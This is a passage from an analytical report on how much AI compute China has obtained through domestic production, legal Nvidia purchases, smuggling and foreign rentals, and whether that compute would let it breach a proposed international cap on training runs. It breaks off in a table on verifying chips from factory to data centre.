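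It is hard to tell how many programmers use Huawei's software. Tom's Hardware reported more than four million in May 2026, but in September Huawei itself claimed only 5,270 monthly active developers. The larger number may include everyone who has ever registered.

DeepSeek could return to Nvidia chips when its training run on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. iFlytek, which has faced US export restrictions since 2019, had a much stronger reason to keep working on the problems until it finished its models. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model using only Chinese chips would be in iFlytek's position.

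## How many foreign chips does China obtain?

A Chinese government that wanted to break a ban could also use foreign chips. Chinese companies have bought some foreign AI chips legally, smuggled others past US export controls, and rented more in data centres abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that they have bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally and rented about a million. Estimates of the smuggled chips range from about 200,000 H100-equivalents to 1.6 million by the end of 2025.

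How China gets a chip affects whether other states can later cut off its access. They can disconnect a Chinese customer from a data centre in Malaysia, but they can't take back a chip that is already in Shenzhen.

### What US rules have let through

The United States first restricted sales of finished AI chips to China in October 2022. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. Until then, the policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

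The first rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the connections. Its A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 they were based on. Chinese companies bought nearly 240,000 of the modified chips in about a year.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its connection speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's arithmetic speed relative to its area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this limit was meant to stop buyers from getting round the rules with large numbers of smaller chips. The new rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the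 time but very fast memory.

The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of what China bought legally, which draw mostly on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | On sale to China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
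| AMD chips | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | about 2 million | about 460,000 |

The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips but less than half of their total arithmetic speed. Its fast memory may make it better than an H100 for running a finished model, but each of the 116,000 H800s is far more useful for training than an H20.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Nvidia's Chinese sales still rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same period, but its sales elsewhere grew faster. During these years, the export controls held down China's share of the world's AI chips, but the number of chips in China kept growing.

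### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped most sales. It agreed to allow sales again in July, but then China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. On its November earnings call, Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales.

The same thing happened with a much better chip, the H200. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department published the rules in January 2026. The H200 has more memory than an H100 and is as fast at arithmetic, so each one adds almost seven times as much to China's compute as an H20.

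The rules set several conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China could receive at most half as many chips as went to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Licences reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), so the ten buyers could have imported up to 750,000 H200s in total.

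American officials hoped that access to the H200 would weaken China's drive to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese officials also saw this possibility. They asked the big internet companies how many H200s they needed, and considered making imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. By July 2026 they were reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s for training, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

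In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. That fits the deliveries to the internet companies but is about a ninth of the reported stockpile. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than the sources believe.

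If the Hong Kong stockpile exists, China could obtain several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by reversing its decision on an import permit. The city is under Beijing's control, and US export rules treat it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia had asked to sell Blackwell chips there, but the Trump administration never agreed.

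The halt may have made little difference at first. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Low imports in 2026 are poor evidence that US controls work, because they partly reflect China's own policy of refusing chips. Beijing could reverse that policy much faster than it could build a chip factory.

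Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that need no licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. US rules restrict any chip that scores 4,800 or more on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a card below the limit has at most 30% of its speed, and 3 million of them would add at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents. That would match Huawei's output for 2026, if Nvidia delivers them all. But cards of this type usually lack the fast connections that large training runs need.

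### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Epoch AI makes two separate estimates, one from chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains outside China and one from chips that turn up for sale inside it. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip normally goes through both stages.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a student with six chips, and the largest about 80,000 chips. Together they come to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

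smuggled chips = credible reported chips / detection rate

The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, at a detection rate of about 25%. This implies that Epoch AI treats about 130,000 of the reported H100-equivalents as credible. The next table keeps the 130,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
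| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, although a note to the study gives 60% as the upper end. It chose 25% partly by analogy with its rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. This is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, and the table shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on it.

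The second estimate starts from the number of sellers in China. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

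For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with 204 to 12,000 chips each. The middle of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total is

75 × 1,560 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The actual model draws thousands of random values from each range instead of using the middle of each range. For 2025 it allows for much larger sellers, because one company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the three-month ban on the H20. The median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

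Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute inside China at the median and more than half at the upper end.

The combined range is narrower than either model's own range. That is reasonable if the two models' errors are unrelated, since one will often be too high when the other is too low. But both models use some of the same cases and news reports, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

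Other researchers have reached similar figures, but their estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that number and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI took the ranges in its market model for 2024 from the same think tank. If the think tank misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

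### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, and neither had been proven when Epoch AI published the study in April 2026.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department has charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. According to the indictment, the front company could not have used so many servers itself and sent most of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers went to China.

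ChinaTalk's model raised its median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of charges in a single case.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but that Nvidia had listed only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unlisted processors would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. They may have gone to China, but the discrepancy does not show where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. By November 2026 the US government reportedly wanted to add Megaspeed to a list of restricted companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

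If only half of the Supermicro servers and none of the Megaspeed chips reached China, the reported total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 100,000. But prosecutors learned about the Supermicro shipments only after a very large number of servers had left the factory, which suggests that other schemes of similar size could have gone unnoticed.

Smuggled chips are also harder to use. Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair a large cluster. They have also become more expensive. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China wanted about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, and more than three times that amount for a server with Blackwell chips. An internet company might not pay such prices for long, but a government that needed a few thousand chips for a forbidden project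 could easily afford them. At $900,000 per server, 1,000 H200s would cost about $113 million.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing power does not in itself send the customer any of these, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Japan, and the customer in China received only the results.

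Chinese companies have made heavy use of chips in foreign data centres. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s. Many such contracts run for five to seven years.

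The total is very uncertain because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up the known projects, allowed for undiscovered ones, and estimated about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. King finds evidence for about 670,000. The biggest known project may be a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Johor, Malaysia.

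King also gives an upper limit of 9 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers sold roughly 20 million between 2022 and 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, removing the chips that American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million, and removing other chips that are not for rent leaves 9 million. Chinese companies would have had to rent every available chip in the world to reach this limit, so it is a poor estimate of how many they did rent. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit.

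Distance is not a serious obstacle to China using rented chips abroad for large training runs, as the models that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained in Southeast Asia show. ChinaTalk doubts that China could do this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But during training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other, which a cluster in Johor can do within one building. A developer in Beijing only has to send the training data once and collect the finished model. Whether the rented chips are in a few large clusters or many small ones matters more than their distance from China.

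### The new rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule to close this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will supply a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and providers that already have such customers must get one by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

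The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). On this scale an H100 scores its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

- one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- the limit: 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 50 times over the limit. But 760 H100s running at 40% utilisation could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about 39 days. The limit could therefore slow China's AI industry considerably without preventing a breach of a low ceiling. The same cluster would need more than a century to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

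It is too early to tell how strictly Washington will apply the rule. Officials will decide each licence application separately, so they could let many existing contracts continue. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority under existing law. Customers may also hide behind intermediaries, although the rule covers indirect access and requires suppliers to treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. The rule applies even when someone else uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

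The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, The Vanguard USA reported. At the Supermicro servers' price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, that revenue would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, so the bank seems to have expected Chinese renting to grow to several times its 2025 level. Nvidia says it will lose no revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips.

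The government of the country where rented chips are located has more direct power over them than Washington does. It can order a data centre to close a customer's account or cut its network connection, and the hardware stays where it is. This makes rented chips the easiest part of China's supply to remove if the host country joins a coalition. Malaysia took a first step in November, when its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

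Host countries also have reasons to ignore evasion of export controls. The Carnegie Endowment expects the South-East Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the new capacity is for Chinese customers. To pressure these governments, the United States now requires licences for most chip exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures of its own, so a host country may have to antagonise either the United States or China.

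A host also has to act before the customer finishes training a model. After that, the customer can copy the weights to China over the internet and run them on chips there.

### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk combines all these sources with Chinese production to estimate China's total supply up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
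| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first row includes Huawei chips with foreign dies and memory, so it overstates what China could have made alone. The estimate also doesn't account for chips that have broken down.

A second ChinaTalk article worked from demand. It estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but the second author describes his method as largely guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

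A Chinese government speech provides another rough check on the table's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. According to a reader's comment on the first article, the speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

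Despite these numbers, China has a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, compared with about 25% for Google alone. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Smuggled chips would add about three percentage points, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and rented chips about five, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

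China has therefore obtained a lot of compute despite the controls, but they have still kept it far behind. Smugglers may have brought in as much compute as Chinese companies bought legally, and renting probably added more than either. But if China still provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue, as it did in 2021, it would have spent about $30 billion with the company in the third quarter of Nvidia's 2027 financial year. Its purchases of licensed Hopper chips came to $2.4 billion. Part of that difference is due to Beijing's import limits rather than US controls.

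China's supply has also grown since those estimates. If its chipmakers produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as estimated in the previous section, there will be almost 3 million inside the country by the end of the year, even if new imports, smuggling and chip rentals all stop.

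## Is China's present compute enough to break a ban?

China could break a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP with a tiny fraction of the chips it already has. It is much less certain whether all the chips it has would be enough to build superintelligence.

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio matters in a race, but a ban sets a fixed limit, so China's ability to break it depends on how much compute China itself has. If American companies doubled their compute, China would fall further behind but could exceed the limit as easily as before.

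### From the whole stock to a single cluster

Suppose that China has 2 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimates for the end of 2025, and that each performs 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Together they deliver

2,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

They would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 21 minutes. In about a week they would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025.

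Nobody could carry out such a run. Many companies own these chips and keep them in data centres across the country. The chips also come from different makers, which use different software, connections and number formats. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Even when all the chips are the same, one slow or faulty machine can hold up thousands of others.

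Most of the chips are also in use. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. By Cunningham's estimates, serving DeepSeek's paying customers could take up a large share of them. A government could order companies to hand over their chips, but millions of users would notice when the services stopped.

A single large cluster is a fairer test. With 100,000 H100s at the same utilisation, a developer would need about seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and 21 weeks to match Grok 4's total. China already has a site of nearly this size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses only Ascend chips, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s by August 2026 and will have about 104,000 by the end of the year.

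The table uses a utilisation of 30% for Horinger, because Huawei reported that figure for a training run on about 6,000 Ascends.

| Size of training run | 2 million H100s | 100,000 H100s | Horinger, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft's ceiling) | 21 minutes | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 7 days | 21 weeks | 34 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP (highest proposed ceiling) | 14 days | 41 weeks | 16 months |

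The Horinger column is still optimistic because the chips are in three buildings in two separate zones, which may not be able to work on one run, and because the calculation leaves out time lost to breakdowns. Cunningham assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress only 40% to 75% of the time. At 40%, Horinger would need 30 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^27.

These delays would hardly matter under a low ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP, because 100 H100s could reach it within ten months, and those chips are only 0.005% of the assumed national stock. The delays would matter a lot under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, because reaching it in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, or 5% of the stock, working as one cluster.

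### Chinese companies have already done it

Epoch AI's data on training runs include at least eight Chinese models from May 2025 to January 2026 that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. They come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Most took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

A newer model, LongCat-2.0, is a better test of what China could do without Nvidia. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company that developed it, says it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to the company's own description of the model, *LongCat-2.0*.

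Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to calculate the output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. LongCat-2.0 therefore took about

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Cunningham estimates that the run lasted about 33 days, so the cluster would have passed the ceiling on the fourth day. Outsiders cannot verify Meituan's account, but he finds it technically feasible and consistent.

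The chips used to train LongCat-2.0 may contain more foreign parts than Meituan's announcement suggests. Meituan said they had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips. Cunningham thinks they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. Huawei made many of its 910Bs with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. LongCat-2.0 therefore shows that China can train a large model on Ascend-class chips, but not that it could have made all the parts itself.

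Leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training. But if a coalition cut off all new supplies, China would still have its existing chips. Even if 90% of the assumed stock stopped working, the rest could in theory pass 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Many estimates of this gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can only access through the developer. This reasonably approximates a comparison of the two countries because China makes most of the leading open-weight models and the United States makes most of the leading closed ones.

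In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The best Chinese model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, seems to have been slightly further behind. It was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, which implies a lag of five to eight months. However, the margins of error are several points wide.

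The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well leading open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older.

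AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The results also don't show whether Chinese developers can match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026 whose advances in cyber capability were among the largest AISI had seen.

Other tests point to a somewhat longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used nine tests in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and found DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. Two of the tests used questions that developers could not have seen in advance. In the autumn, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported lags of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a furniture assembly test.

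Developers' own results can make the gap look much smaller. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 test results, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But when AISI and CAISI tested the model together, it was far behind the leading American models at attacking software (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, 2026). CAISI notes that this comparison relied on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost half.

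A ban would have little margin even if Chinese developers were a year behind American ones. If it took effect when American models were just short of a dangerous level, Chinese models would already be close to that level.

### Learning from American models

Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers combined, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

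One reason is that they can copy methods. In 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had their own within months, some using much less compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI's very rough guess for OpenAI's model is ten times as much. Methods also spread when researchers change jobs or publish their results, and even without the details, rivals learn that a method works. Chinese developers have also made important advances, which American companies can copy.

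Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed to get close to the frontier severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It could also produce models with uneven abilities. If American companies block answers about attacking software, a model trained on their models' other answers may be weak at it, which could help explain Kimi K3's poor results.

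A FLOP limit is badly suited to stopping distillation. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek used R1's output to train a smaller model with 32 billion weights, which scored 73% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%. By the formula above, training a model of that size on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in a day and a half. That is less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require monitoring.

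But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up. If a ban stopped American companies from training stronger models, a secret Chinese project could still learn from the existing ones. To go much further, it would have to rely on its own research and trial and error.

### A fixed ceiling permits more each year

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It can come from a better design for the model, better training data or a more efficient way to adjust the weights. Its effect on a ban is easy to calculate. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C FLOP today will take

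C / g^t

after t years. A ceiling that stays at 10^24 FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 for g, while other researchers have proposed about 6, or 16 to 60. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest is based on how well models predict text. The higher ones compare scores on tests of ability, so they also include gains from better data and from learning from stronger models.

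| Yearly improvement | Improvement over three years | What a run of 10^24 FLOP could then match, in today's FLOP | Compute then needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 216× | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 16× | 4,096× | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 60× | 216,000× | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.3 × 10^21 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3× a year, training a model as good as Grok 4 would still take far more compute than the ceiling allows after three years. At 6× a year, it would take only slightly more than the ceiling. At 16×, a developer could train one legally with the inspectors' approval, and at 60×, without telling them. To stop the capability allowed under the ceiling from rising at 60× a year, the coalition would have to lower the ceiling within three years to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in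 about three hours.

The highest estimates deserve some suspicion because they depend heavily on which models are compared. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index using only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly beating Grok 4's score from six months earlier. This comparison suggests an 86-fold improvement in compute efficiency in half a year, but Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, since GPT-5 beat it within a month of Grok 4's release with perhaps an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 may also have benefited from distillation.

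A ban would probably slow algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, developers spend most of their compute on experiments. They often need large experiments to learn whether a new method still works at scale. Some of the best methods, including the transformer, save more compute in large runs than in small ones. The MIRI draft would forbid the large runs and much of the research. Scher and colleagues warn that if progress continued anyway, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

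### Could China get to superintelligence first?

In an open race, China's shortage of compute would still put it at a serious disadvantage, because AI has improved through more compute as well as better methods. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, growth of almost 4× a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

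China would struggle to keep up with that. The Horinger site has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the United States. Cunningham notes that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses for a new model, because of the experiments that come before it. If so, a company with 100,000 H100s would need about two years for a whole project on Grok 4's scale, compared with 21 weeks for the final run alone. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's co-founder and chief scientist, as saying that the gap with the United States may be widening.

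These are good reasons to expect the United States to win a race, but a ban is meant to stop the race. If American companies complied with the ban, China could take much longer and still be first.

A ban that held training runs at a fixed size would slow China down too. If scale grows 4× a year and methods improve 3×, the combined gain is 12× a year. With scale fixed, only the 3× gain from methods remains, and developers would need about two years and three months to make what is now one year's progress. A state that secretly kept scaling up could avoid part of that delay, but its supply of hidden chips would limit how much.

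How long a secret project would take depends on how much compute superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. If it would take 10^29 FLOP with present methods, 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 79 years. But if the project's researchers made their methods 3× more efficient each year, the requirement would fall to 10^27 FLOP in a little over four years, and the same cluster could finish the run in 41 weeks. The whole project would take about five years with no new chips, or about three and a half years if efficiency improved 6× a year.

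## How would chips be counted and their use checked?

China already has enough chips to break a low ceiling, so an agreement with Beijing would have to establish where those chips are and what their owners are doing with them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks:

- bring the chips that already exist under watch;
- follow every new chip from the factory to a watched site;
- stop the owners of watched chips from using them to break the rules.

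All three tasks have to succeed, because perfect control over data centres achieves little if a factory can secretly sell chips. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus on the misuse of monitored chips and offer less on the other two tasks. The comparison also doesn't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was doing the work honestly at home.

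### Declaring the chips that exist

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site. Each country would also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days.

A large data centre could stay where it is, under the same owner, if the owner admitted inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips later would require two weeks' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them.

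No government seems to have such a register today. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out that US export records show how many chips companies have shipped over the years, but not what any site now holds. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but others pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers, which makes them hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, whose researchers could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips but had identified the buildings for only 15% of them.

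Governments can do better than that, because they can demand sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following month. Inspectors could then start with the sites that intelligence agencies already know about. However, staging would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

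### One batch from factory to data centre

Suppose Huawei orders 25 wafers of Ascend 950 dies from SMIC. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, about 64 of the 143 dies on each wafer work. Each processor needs two, so the order yields enough dies for 800 processors. If a fifth of them fail in packaging, 640 remain, with a combined arithmetic speed equal to that of about 330 H100s. If these processors were outside any control, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

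| Stage | What passes through | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 25 wafers, about 1,600 good dies | Wafers started, test results, destruction of bad dies |
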